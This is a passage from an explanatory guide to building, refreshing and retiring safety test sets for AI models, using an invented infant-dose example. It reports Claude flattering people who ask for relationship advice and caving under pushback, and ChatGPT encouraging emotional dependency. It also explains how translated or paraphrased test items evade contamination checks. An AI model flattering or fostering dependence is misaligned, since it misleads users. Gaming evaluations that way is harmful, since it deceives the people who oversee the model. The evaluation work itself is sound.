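This method works poorly on short questions. The invented prompt "theo had the pink one at like 10 can i give more now hes 7 months" has 65 characters and only four of the 50-character stretches that the method compares. All four contain "pink", so if the training data holds the same message with "red" instead, the overlap is zero and the item counts as clean. "What is the infant dose?" is too short to have any 50-character stretches.

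Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of two sets of programming problems in Olmo 3's training data and tested several such filters on them. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% for one set and 0.6% for the other.

### Detecting contamination in a finished model

An outside evaluator usually can't search the training data and has to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Some methods check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test item, which may mean that the wording was in its training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that two well-known methods of this kind, Min-K% and Min-K%++, work well on exact copies but less well on paraphrases.

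Translating test questions can defeat methods for detecting contamination. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When training included all the translations, every model's score on the original English questions rose by between 3 and 11 percentage points. The detection method Min-K%++ did no better than chance at identifying which questions the models had seen. A second method, which checks whether a model has memorized an answer's original position, gave a clear signal mainly for one model.

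Abbas and colleagues then asked each question in English, Arabic and French and counted how often a model gave the same answer in all three. One model's rate rose from 9% to 80% after it trained on half of the translations. But the rate changed only modestly for the model with the largest gain in score, and a model may also answer consistently because it knows the answer. The infant-dose test covers all languages, so a search for leaked items should include translations.

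Another approach compares a model's scores on the original items with its scores on reworded ones. A model that memorised the originals should do worse on the new wording. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, evaluated this check using published results from models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They subtracted a clean model's gap between the two scores from each contaminated model's gap.

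| What the model trained on | Gap, in percentage points | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's ordinary training items | −1.2 | 0 of 2 |
| The test items | +18.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Paraphrases of the test items | −9.1 | 0 of 8 |

Subtracting the clean model's gap was essential. On one benchmark, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because the new wording was harder. The check missed every model trained on paraphrases. New items on the same skills revealed those models, which scored 33 points higher on the paraphrases than on the new items. A company whose training scenarios resemble its test therefore needs to write new questions rather than reword the old ones.

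According to the *Section 6* entry in the online digest of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about charts, were in the training data. Anthropic wrote new variants, and all the models it tested scored higher on them than on the originals. The digest cites this as a sign that memorisation had little effect, but the variants may have been easier. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination.

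Later training can also hide signs of contamination, a problem that *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examines. So a clean result from any of these checks is weak evidence that the model never saw the test.

### Comparing the old set with a fresh sample

A company with live traffic can get new questions by drawing another sample. Suppose its new model fails on 6 of the 600 prompts in the old infant-dose set (1%) and on 18 of 600 fresh ones (3%). The gap and its 95% margin of error are

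$$0.03 - 0.01 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{600} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{600}} \approx 0.020 \pm 0.016$$

so the true gap is probably between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fresh sample has to come from the same sampling frame, with the same rewriting and the same grader, or those differences could produce the gap.

Even then, the cause may be drift. Parents may have begun asking harder questions, perhaps because a new syrup comes in a different strength. Rates of misbehaviour can change a good deal without a new model. In OpenAI's study, the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although product updates caused some of that variation.

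To tell the two explanations apart, the company can run both samples through an older model that finished training before the first set existed. That model can't have trained on either sample, so any gap in its results must come from the questions or from chance.

| Model (invented results) | Failures on old set | Failures on fresh sample | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 6 of 600 (1%) | 18 of 600 (3%) | 2 points |
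| Older model, if the questions got harder | 30 of 600 (5%) | 42 of 600 (7%) | 2 points |
| Older model, if only the new model's score is inflated | 30 of 600 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 0 points |

Real results are unlikely to be this clear. In the last row, the new model's gap is two points larger than the older model's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 2.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the company would need about 2,600 prompts in each sample, or fewer if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. A paediatrician could also read the 18 fresh failures. If most of them involve the new syrup, drift is the better explanation.

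The older model should be about as capable as the new one, because harder questions may affect a weak model differently. Xiao and Cheng tried to identify clean models by date and had trouble finding suitable ones. In one dataset of 12 models, nine of 11 benchmarks had no clean model. In a larger dataset, the only clean models were old and weak, and the estimated effect on one benchmark was positive or negative depending on how they averaged it. The company can avoid this by saving a copy of its best model on the day it builds the test.

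Repeated tuning can also create a gap between scores on the old set and a fresh sample, because a version chosen for its high score on the old set may have scored well there partly by luck. The company should therefore choose between versions on a development set and save the main test for the final candidate.

### Publishing the test or keeping it closed

Outsiders can check a published test. Paediatricians elsewhere could find a wrong dose in an answer key, and researchers could run the same prompts on every company's models, as Sheahan and Carroll did with WildChat. If the test is unpublished, readers have to trust the company's score. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in an election test based on patterns in real use. Readers can't tell from the score alone how hard the requests were, or whether training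 scenarios drew on the same patterns.

The argument for keeping a test closed is that publishing it may soon spoil it. Even well-meaning developers can lose track of what they have trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first said that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Anthropic later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test set. The reported scores remained usable because they came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on.

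Xiao and Cheng's results weaken the case for closed tests if the goal is to rank models. Across 47 public models, the ranking from the original items and the ranking from paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997. But these were mostly older open models, and paraphrases can't reveal training on other paraphrases, though the correlation with a ranking based on new items was still 0.972. The infant-dose test also has to show whether a failure rate is low enough, which a ranking can't do.

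The company could publish the specification, the grading rule and about 50 prompts that clinicians wrote for the purpose, and keep the other prompts closed. Prompts that contain parents' own words would have to stay closed anyway. Outside paediatricians could then criticise the rule, and an independent evaluator could run the closed prompts and publish the score. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, who has less reason than the company to want a good score.

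## Refreshing and retiring the test set

A test set can go out of date even if it stays out of every model's training data. Parents may start asking different questions. The product may change, so that the same question reaches the model with a photo, a saved memory or a search tool. Or models may improve until nearly all of them pass, and the test no longer shows which one is safer.

Suppose that photo questions make up 10% of infant-medicine use when the company builds its test, and that it gives its photo prompts 10% of the weight. The model fails on 5% of questions with a photo and 1% of those without, so the true failure rate is

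$$0.10 \times 5\% + 0.90 \times 1\% = 1.4\%$$

A year later the app has a camera button, and 40% of the questions come with a photo:

$$0.40 \times 5\% + 0.60 \times 1\% = 2.6\%$$

The rate of bad answers on the old set is still 1.4%. The model is no worse at either kind of question, but nearly twice as many parents now get a bad answer.

If the company knows the new share of photos, it can correct the score by changing the prompts' weights to match, but the correction won't be very precise. A set of 600 prompts with 10% photos has only 60 photo prompts. If the model fails on three of them, its failure rate on photos is 5%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the company needs more photo prompts.

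Reweighting the test set can't help if it contains nothing like the new situation. Suppose the assistant gains a memory feature and remembers from March that the baby weighs 6 kg. By August he weighs 8 kg, so a dose based on the remembered weight is too small. If it remembers his older brother's weight instead, the dose is too large. Prompts written before the assistant had memory don't test for either mistake.

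### How fast use changes

OpenAI classifies a million consumer ChatGPT messages a month by topic and publishes the results. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all the files released in October 2026.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance, including health questions | 26.1% | 28.1% |
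| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Sent by users aged 65 or over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

These are large changes for two years, but some people may have moved to other products. The data exclude business accounts and Codex, and OpenAI's page *Signals individual data* notes that the data probably underrepresent technical use. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding tasks moving from Claude.ai to more automated workflows. A use can therefore disappear from a company's sampling frame while people continue it in another product.

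Infant-dose questions would fall under practical guidance, which barely changed, but the mix of questions within a category can change even when its total is steady. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) covers about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026, from 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. Health was the most common topic, and it was a third more common with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5.

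They also found that the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. So the model causes some of the drift. If it ends an answer with "Tell me his weight and I'll work out the dose", the parent's next message may be just "8.2", which few older conversations would contain. The participants had at least 100 conversations each, so the figures may be lower for people who only open the app when a child is ill.

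Individual users' habits change too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is a running total, so it could not have fallen.

A company shouldn't rebuild its test because of usage changes that reverse within days or months. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows personal use of Claude rising every weekend and tax questions surging before the US filing deadline. Usage also changes during school holidays. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations in the previous report, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. The drop was 12 points in countries where students were on a break and only 5 points where they were in term. Questions about babies' fevers probably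 peak in winter, so the company should compare January with the previous January rather than with July.

Public datasets are a poor guide to how fast a particular product is changing. In the Australian part of WildChat, self-expression rose from 14% of conversations in December 2024 to 60% in June 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). ChatGPT as a whole had no similar shift, and practical guidance was its largest topic in every month from March 2025. A small group of heavy users can probably change the mix of topics on a free research service like WildChat.

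### Whether older prompts give worse forecasts

A change in topics doesn't necessarily make a test less accurate. The best evidence on this comes from Williams and colleagues, who split the errors in their GPT-5.4 forecasts into two parts.

| Comparison | What causes the difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on conversations from its own release, against GPT-5.4 live | The replay environment |
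| GPT-5.4 replayed on conversations from GPT-5.2's release, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The older prompts |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on conversations from GPT-5.2's release, against GPT-5.4 live | Both, which is the error in the actual forecast |

The two parts of the forecast error multiply, so they can partly cancel out. Suppose the live failure rate is 4%, a replay of the model's own conversations gives 2%, and a replay of older ones gives 3%. The replay environment has halved the rate, and the older prompts have raised it by half. The final forecast of 3% is off by a factor of only 1.33, which is smaller than either error alone.

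The replay environment caused most of OpenAI's largest errors, while the older prompts alone accounted for a factor of about 2.5 at most. The team found this somewhat surprising and suspects the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between its sampling pipeline and the live product's. A company with a bad forecast should therefore check its replay system before collecting new prompts.

But the older prompts were only about six to fifteen weeks older than the live conversations. The prompts came from December 2025 and January 2026, and the conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. A test set that stays in use for two years could do much worse. WildChat's conversations were two to three years old and still gave useful forecasts, but Sheahan and Carroll found that these forecasts were worst where use had changed most.

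For the typical category, misbehaviour rates also varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though the largest changes came with new models. It isn't clear how much of the variation within a deployment came from users, because OpenAI was also updating the product. Chance probably contributed too. The study lists about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5 over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates came from that sample, a misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would have turned up only once or twice in a typical week, so one extra case could double the measured rate.

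The team had taken its prompts from a long period because that covers more situations and is less affected by the season. After seeing the weekly results, it thought the most recent conversations might have been the better choice, since they are closest to what the new model will face. For questions about infant doses, the company could draw most prompts from the last few months and add a separate stratum from the previous winter.

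Using recent prompts doesn't prepare a test set for a sudden change in what models can do. Williams and colleagues studied successive models in one series and warn against treating their results as evidence about such changes. Suppose an assistant gains the ability to order medicine from a pharmacy. Parents will ask it to, and it may order the wrong strength. Even conversations from the day before the feature launched would contain no such requests, so someone has to write those prompts by hand.

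### A maintenance routine

The company can keep the infant-dose test current with four regular jobs.

1. **Count the use again.** Every month, run the inclusion classifier on a new sample of a million conversations. Have authorised reviewers label some of the ones it accepts and narrowly rejects, because a classifier written for typed questions may miss a photo with the message "how much?". Cluster sizes are no substitute for this count. Cluster boundaries change from run to run, and Anthropic draws a separate sample for each outside study. A sample that spans a model release is useful too. Anthropic chose one for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so that METR could compare use before and after.

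2. **Compare the mix.** Count the features most likely to affect the answer, such as photos, language and whether the parent gives the weight. Then work out what the failure rate would be with the new shares. The company might decide in advance to refresh the set if this differs from the reported rate by more than half a point. It should use all the conversations that the classifier finds. If photos rise from 10% to 13% and there are 3,600 conversations in each month, the margin of error on the rise is about 1.5 points, so the change is probably real. With 600 in each month the margin is 3.6 points, and it could be chance.

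3. **Replace some of the prompts.** If the company replaces the oldest 200 of its 600 prompts every six months, none will stay in the set for more than 18 months. The new ones should come from accounts reserved for testing, and they can also fill gaps left by users who deleted their conversations. It is tempting to drop the prompts that every model passes, but that would raise the failure rate without any change in the models or the parents.

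4. **Run the old and new versions on the same models.** Otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or from the prompts.

The photo example shows why the last job matters. Suppose photo questions make up 10% of the weight in version 1 of the test and 40% in version 2. The current model fails on 5% of photo questions and 1% of the rest. A new model fails on 2.5% of photo questions and the same 1% of the rest.

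| Expected failure rate (invented) | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| New model | 1.15% | 1.6% |

The new model has a lower failure rate than the current one on both versions of the test set. But if the company had run only version 1 on the current model and only version 2 on the new one, the failure rate would seem to have risen from 1.4% to 1.6%. The company also can't use one model's results to convert another model's failure rate from version 1 to version 2. Going from version 1 to version 2 multiplies the current model's rate by 1.9 but the new model's by only 1.4, because the new model has less trouble with photos.

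Real scores would be noisier than this. If the two models' failures were unrelated, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 1.6 points with the 600 prompts in version 2, which is larger than the difference itself. Giving both models the same prompts reduces this margin if they tend to fail on the same ones.

A new grader can also change the scores, even if the prompts stay the same. OpenAI had changed its graders after it published the GPT-5 system card, so Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's rates before comparing them with GPT-5.4's. The test set's version number should therefore cover the answer keys, weights, grader and tools as well as the prompts. If the company keeps the old model's answers, it can regrade them without running the model again. New prompts have to be run on the old model, which an outside evaluator can do only until the provider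 withdraws it.

### Events that call for an early refresh

Some changes can't wait for the next scheduled refresh. Williams and colleagues name new applications, world events, new third-party tools, privacy updates and seasons as things that can alter the mix of conversations. For the infant-dose test, the company could prepare for events like these:

| Event | First response |
|---|---|
| A regulator changes the dosing advice, or a syrup comes out in a new strength | Correct the answer keys that day and regrade the stored answers |
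| The product gains photos, memory or a link to a pharmacy | Write prompts by hand before the launch, then add ones based on real use |
| The product launches in a new country, or an advertising campaign brings in many new users | Check the classifier on the new users' conversations and compare the mix |
| There is an outbreak, or a common medicine runs short | Sample those weeks as a separate stratum |
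| New privacy settings change whose conversations the company may use | Check whether any change in the mix comes from the new sampling frame |
| The live failure rate is far from the forecast | Find the cause before replacing any prompts |

A product launch can shift use within months. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide after the company released a new image tool in April 2026. The share had been growing since the start of the year, so the tool wasn't the only reason. In Brazil and Colombia, multimedia requests were more than 10% of messages, which shows that a worldwide average can hide the places where a test is most out of date.

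Advertising can also change who uses a chatbot. Personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations over a period that included Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign, and PPC Land attributes the rise to more casual users signing up. New users may write less complete medical questions than people who have used a chatbot for years.

### When every model passes

A test set can also stop being useful because models have become too good at it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest anyone could expect. They examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29.

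They measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best model's score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best's, $s_5$, with the uncertainty in that gap:

$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right], \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items. An $S$ of 1 means the scores are identical, and 0.7 or above counts as high saturation. Suppose five models take the infant-dose test, and the best fails on three of the 600 prompts (0.5%) and the fifth-best on nine (1.5%). $S$ is then about 0.88, so the test is highly saturated.

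This result depends on Akhtar and colleagues' unusual choice to divide by $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$, which they made to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the analysis. With $n$, the same scores give an $S$ of only 0.05. When the researchers tried $n$ on their own data, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, so the figure of 29 out of 60 is less reliable than the ranking. Even so, the usual formula doesn't separate the best model from the fifth-best with confidence, because the one-point gap between them has a margin of error of 1.1 points.

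Larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Older ones tended to be more saturated, although the simple trend with age wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against closed tests. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger sets, regular refreshes and rotating hidden subsets.

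Scores can also stop improving before they reach the maximum. If every model fails the same 18 of the 600 prompts, those prompts may be hard, or their answer keys may be wrong. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions. A paediatrician should read all 18 prompts before anyone concludes that models can't improve.

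The company wants a safety test to saturate near zero failures. A saturated test is less useful for choosing between models, but the company may still need it to check that the failure rate is low enough. With no failures in 600 prompts, the true rate could still be 0.5%. On a service with ten million conversations a day, of which 0.36% concern infant doses, that rate would produce 180 bad answers a day. If the company can't accept that many, it needs a larger test or one of the methods for rare failures.

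### Retiring the set

The company should write down the conditions for retirement when it builds the test. Otherwise it might be tempted to call the test outdated just after a new model has done badly on it.

One good reason to retire a test is that models have solved the problem. Before retiring the infant-dose test, the company could require three successive models to stay below the failure limit on both the representative and the hard prompts. It should also confirm the result on a fresh sample, in case the old prompts have leaked into training, and in live traffic.

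The company could then add about 50 of the prompts to the general safety suite it runs on every model. These would reveal a serious decline but could easily miss a small one. If a later model fails on 10% of infant-dose questions, it has a 99.5% chance of failing at least one of the 50 prompts. If it fails on 2%, the chance is only 64%. The company should keep the full set and run it again whenever a model fails one of the 50, or when one of the events in the table above occurs.

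A test may also outlast the use it covers. If the classifier finds only 100 infant-dose conversations in a million instead of 3,600, a dedicated test may no longer be worth the paediatricians' time. But before retiring the test, the company should check whether parents are now asking elsewhere, such as a pharmacy's chatbot that runs on the same model. Those conversations were never in the sampling frame.

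If the prompts have leaked into training data, the company should stop reporting scores from them straight away, however common the use is, and build a replacement from new conversations.

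## Two real cases from discovery to test result

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published enough about one kind of bad answer for readers to trace it from live traffic to a test result. Anthropic studied sycophancy towards people who ask for personal advice. OpenAI studied emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to ChatGPT at the expense of other people and the model encourages the attachment. Both companies were already worried about these behaviours, rather than discovering them in an unexpected cluster, and used real conversations to learn how common they were and where they happened.

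### Where Claude flattered people who wanted advice

For its April 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and narrowed it in stages. The last two figures in this table are calculated from percentages in the study.

| Stage | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Random sample from March and April 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| After keeping unique users | about 639,000 |
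| User asks what they should do in their own life | 37,657 |
| Guidance about relationships | about 4,500 |
| Sycophantic guidance about relationships | about 1,100 |

Anthropic sorted the guidance conversations into nine domains: relationships, career, personal development, finance, law, health, parenting, ethics and spirituality. The list drew on earlier research on advice and covered 98% of the conversations. A conversation about several domains counted only under the main one.

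An automatic classifier then checked for sycophancy by judging whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. By this standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In one common pattern, Claude agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

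Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they accounted for about a third of the sycophancy, more than any other domain. Some evidence also suggests that bad relationship advice does real damage. In an earlier study of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Anthropic found that exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions occurred at the highest rate in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In one group of 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives and former partners, and many regretted it immediately. Those cases don't show how often this happens, because Anthropic had searched for people who seemed to have acted on Claude's advice.

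The 9% depends heavily on the definition of sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark of social sycophancy, compares 11 models with people who answered the same requests for advice. The models validated the user in 72% of cases, compared with 22% for the people, and left the user's framing unchallenged in 88%, compared with 60%. Validating someone is often harmless, so these figures don't contradict Anthropic's. But the 9% doesn't show whether Claude flatters people less than most models do or Anthropic's definition is more lenient. Running Anthropic's classifier on advice written by people would help settle that.

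### Pushback and the training scenarios

Anthropic next looked for what made relationship conversations different. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

This is a useful clue, but it explains less than it seems to. If pushback were all that mattered, the expected rate of sycophancy for relationships would be

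$$0.21 \times 18\% + 0.79 \times 9\% \approx 10.9\%$$

and a domain with 15% pushback would have a rate of about 10.4%. The difference is half a percentage point, while the real gap is between 25% for relationships and about 7% for everything else. Something else about these conversations must encourage Claude to agree. Anthropic also mentions that Claude hears only one side of the story, which is true of almost any question about a partner. Part of the link between pushback and sycophancy comes from the classifier's rule as well, because Claude can only abandon its position under pressure if somebody applies some.

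Anthropic then used the finding to create training data. It identified the ways people pushed back in conversations where Claude became sycophantic, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic scenarios around them. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Anthropic used this data to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, its newest models at the time.

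### The stress test

To measure the improvement, Anthropic used conversations that people had shared by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Its privacy-preserving tool found the ones where someone wanted personal guidance and an earlier Claude model had been sycophantic. The new model then received part of each conversation and wrote the next response, a method Anthropic calls prefilling. The new model treats the old model's answers as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction.

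Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The rate also fell across guidance as a whole, and Mythos Preview improved too. In one test conversation, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts themselves weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

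Anthropic had tried a similar test in December 2025 with a broad set of older conversations, without selecting the ones where Claude had done badly. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet in simulated conversations testing the same behaviour, all three scored 70 to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1.

Anthropic attributed the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, sometimes so much that users could find it excessive, and had made Opus 4.5 push back less. The scores are also hard to interpret because some of the older conversations may not have needed correcting, so it isn't clear what a perfect score would be. The April test avoided this problem by starting from known failures.

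### What the halved rate supports

Because the test consists of past failures, a fair comparison requires running the old model on it too. Anthropic seems to have done this, since it cites the stress-test chart when comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6.

A subtler bias can remain even then. Suppose two models each reliably fail on 100 of 1,000 conversations, with no overlap between the two sets of failures. A test built from the old model's failures would give the old model a failure rate of 100% and the new one a rate of zero, although both fail on 10% of the full set. Anthropic says only that "prior generations" had failed in its test conversations. If most of the failures came from models before Opus 4.6, this bias would probably be small. Adding a random sample of guidance conversations would show whether the new models had developed weaknesses that the older ones lacked.

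The strength of the result also depends on the number of conversations. The post's text gives only the ratio between the two models, and the chart shows the rates with Wilson intervals. A Wilson interval is a range of plausible values for a percentage. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ conversations, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

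with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The invented figures below show how much the sample size matters when a rate falls from 40% to 20%.

| Conversations per model (invented) | Old model | New model | Plausible size of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% (29–53%) | 20% (12–32%) | 10–72% |
| 600 | 40% (36–44%) | 20% (17–23%) | 40–59% |

Anthropic describes the improvement as significant, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But "half" could still be a rough estimate.

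People who send feedback aren't typical users either. In its study of the December 2025 conversations, Anthropic warned that feedback probably contains too many notably good or bad exchanges. Users also gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations that risked distorting their judgement, and sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude distorted people's picture of reality. The stress test may therefore contain many people who enjoyed flattery and few who accepted a mildly flattering answer without comment.

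The training scenarios and the test are also similar, since both come from conversations that had led to sycophancy. Some of the gain might be limited to the patterns they share. The new scenarios were all about relationships, so the improvement in other domains is mildly reassuring, but people probably push back in similar ways when they ask about their careers.

A Claude model also did the grading in both training and testing. If the graders miss the same kind of sycophancy, such as flattery that sounds thoughtful, training could teach the new model to flatter in that way and the test wouldn't detect it. The study's main grader was Sonnet 4.5, which had corrected course in only 16.5% of the December conversations. A model may be better at recognising sycophancy than at avoiding it, but it would still be worth checking the grades with human graders or another company's model.

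Anthropic acknowledges several of these limits. Claude's users don't represent the population, and the automatic graders may misclassify conversations. The team revised the graders' instructions and checked a small number of results by hand, using feedback conversations it had permission to read. It also says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because many other things changed between the models. Transcripts don't show what people did after receiving the advice, so the team suggests interviewing them.

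The post doesn't report how often the new models disagree with users for no good reason, although Haiku 4.5 had already shown that training against flattery can go too far.

The test does support the narrower claim that, when a conversation of this kind has already gone wrong, Opus 4.7 is less likely than Opus 4.6 to continue in the same way. It doesn't show that the live rate for relationships fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic could easily check that by running its original classifiers on conversations with the new model. It would need about 150 relationship conversations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, and it could expect to find them among roughly 22,000 users of each model.

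### How OpenAI tested for emotional reliance

Emotional reliance is much rarer than sycophancy, so OpenAI couldn't build a test from a modest random sample. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, finding 1,000 such messages would mean searching more than three million. OpenAI also had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It warned that its estimates might change significantly.

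OpenAI began by writing a guide, which it calls a taxonomy, to what these conversations look like and which responses are good or bad. The guide separates healthy use from exclusive attachment that harms someone's relationships or wellbeing, or leads them to neglect their obligations. For example, if a user says they would rather talk to an AI than to real people, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to respond kindly and encourage contact with others. Outside mental health experts reviewed the company's definitions and policies.

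In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. The test had more than 1,000 conversations, selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. A model graded the responses. OpenAI ran the test on the 3 October update of GPT-5 and, retrospectively, on the 15 August version.

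Clinicians provided a separate check. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with OpenAI's wider work on sensitive conversations. They wrote ideal responses to prompts, analysed and rated the models' answers, and advised on the general approach. For emotional reliance, they compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated the change in live traffic, so there are three results for the same update.

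| How OpenAI measured the change | Compared with | Fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader on the hard conversations | GPT-5 from 15 August | 95% (from 49.3% to 2.4%) |
| Estimate from live traffic | GPT-5 from 15 August | about 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% |

All three results are in the same direction, but their sizes differ greatly. The clinicians used a different comparison model, which could account for much of the gap, and they may also have been stricter than the automatic grader. The hard set's 95% is the least surprising, because OpenAI had chosen those cases where the earlier models were weak.

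Agreement between the clinicians ranged from 71 to 77% on responses about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. If half of the responses were undesirable, 74% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.48. A score of 97.6% therefore means that the model almost always satisfied OpenAI's written rule, but a group of clinicians might still object to many of the same answers.

OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance. Training and testing for the same behaviour makes sense, but the model may have learned the taxonomies' particular examples of a good answer. Neither October document explains how OpenAI kept the training prompts apart from the test prompts, or says whether the clinicians read real users' messages.

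### The forecast for GPT-5.4

Several months later, OpenAI used replay to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance. Williams and colleagues counted responses that encouraged harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the user's relationship with the assistant.

| | Cases per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in live traffic | 12.6 |
| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | 10.6 |
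| GPT-5.4 in live traffic | 32.1 |

The forecast was for a slight fall, but the rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level. The forecast was too low by a factor of three, the third-largest error among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the study. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been slightly more accurate.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the forecast and the live rate. OpenAI drew its prompts from about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. If it replayed one turn from each, the forecast was based on about 21 cases, and the true replay rate was probably between 6.5 and 16 per 100,000. The live rate was based on about 225 cases in about 700,000 conversations, which gives a range of roughly 28 to 36 per 100,000.

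The older prompts may have contributed to the threefold error, but they alone accounted for a factor of about 2.5 at most, so at least some of the error must have come from the replay system. Attachment can develop over many messages, and replaying one response can't show how a slightly warmer manner in GPT-5.4's answers could build up over a live conversation.

It's unclear whether the hard test from October 2025 gave any warning of the rise. The study used hard prompts to make forecasts for some categories, but emotional reliance wasn't one of them. The October results also can't serve as an earlier point on the same trend, because they are for GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The forecasts cover only the Thinking models, which reason before they answer.

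Two of OpenAI's figures are nearly equal but measure different things. The 2025 figure of 0.03%, or 30 per 100,000, is the share of messages that show signs of attachment, while GPT-5.4's 32.1 per 100,000 is the rate of bad responses by the model. Their similarity doesn't mean that ChatGPT responds badly to nearly everyone who is attached to it.

### Sampling, privacy, contamination and upkeep

| | Anthropic: sycophancy in personal guidance | OpenAI: emotional reliance |
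|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Random conversations to find the problem; shared conversations with past failures for the test | Hard cases for the standard test; random user turns for the forecast |
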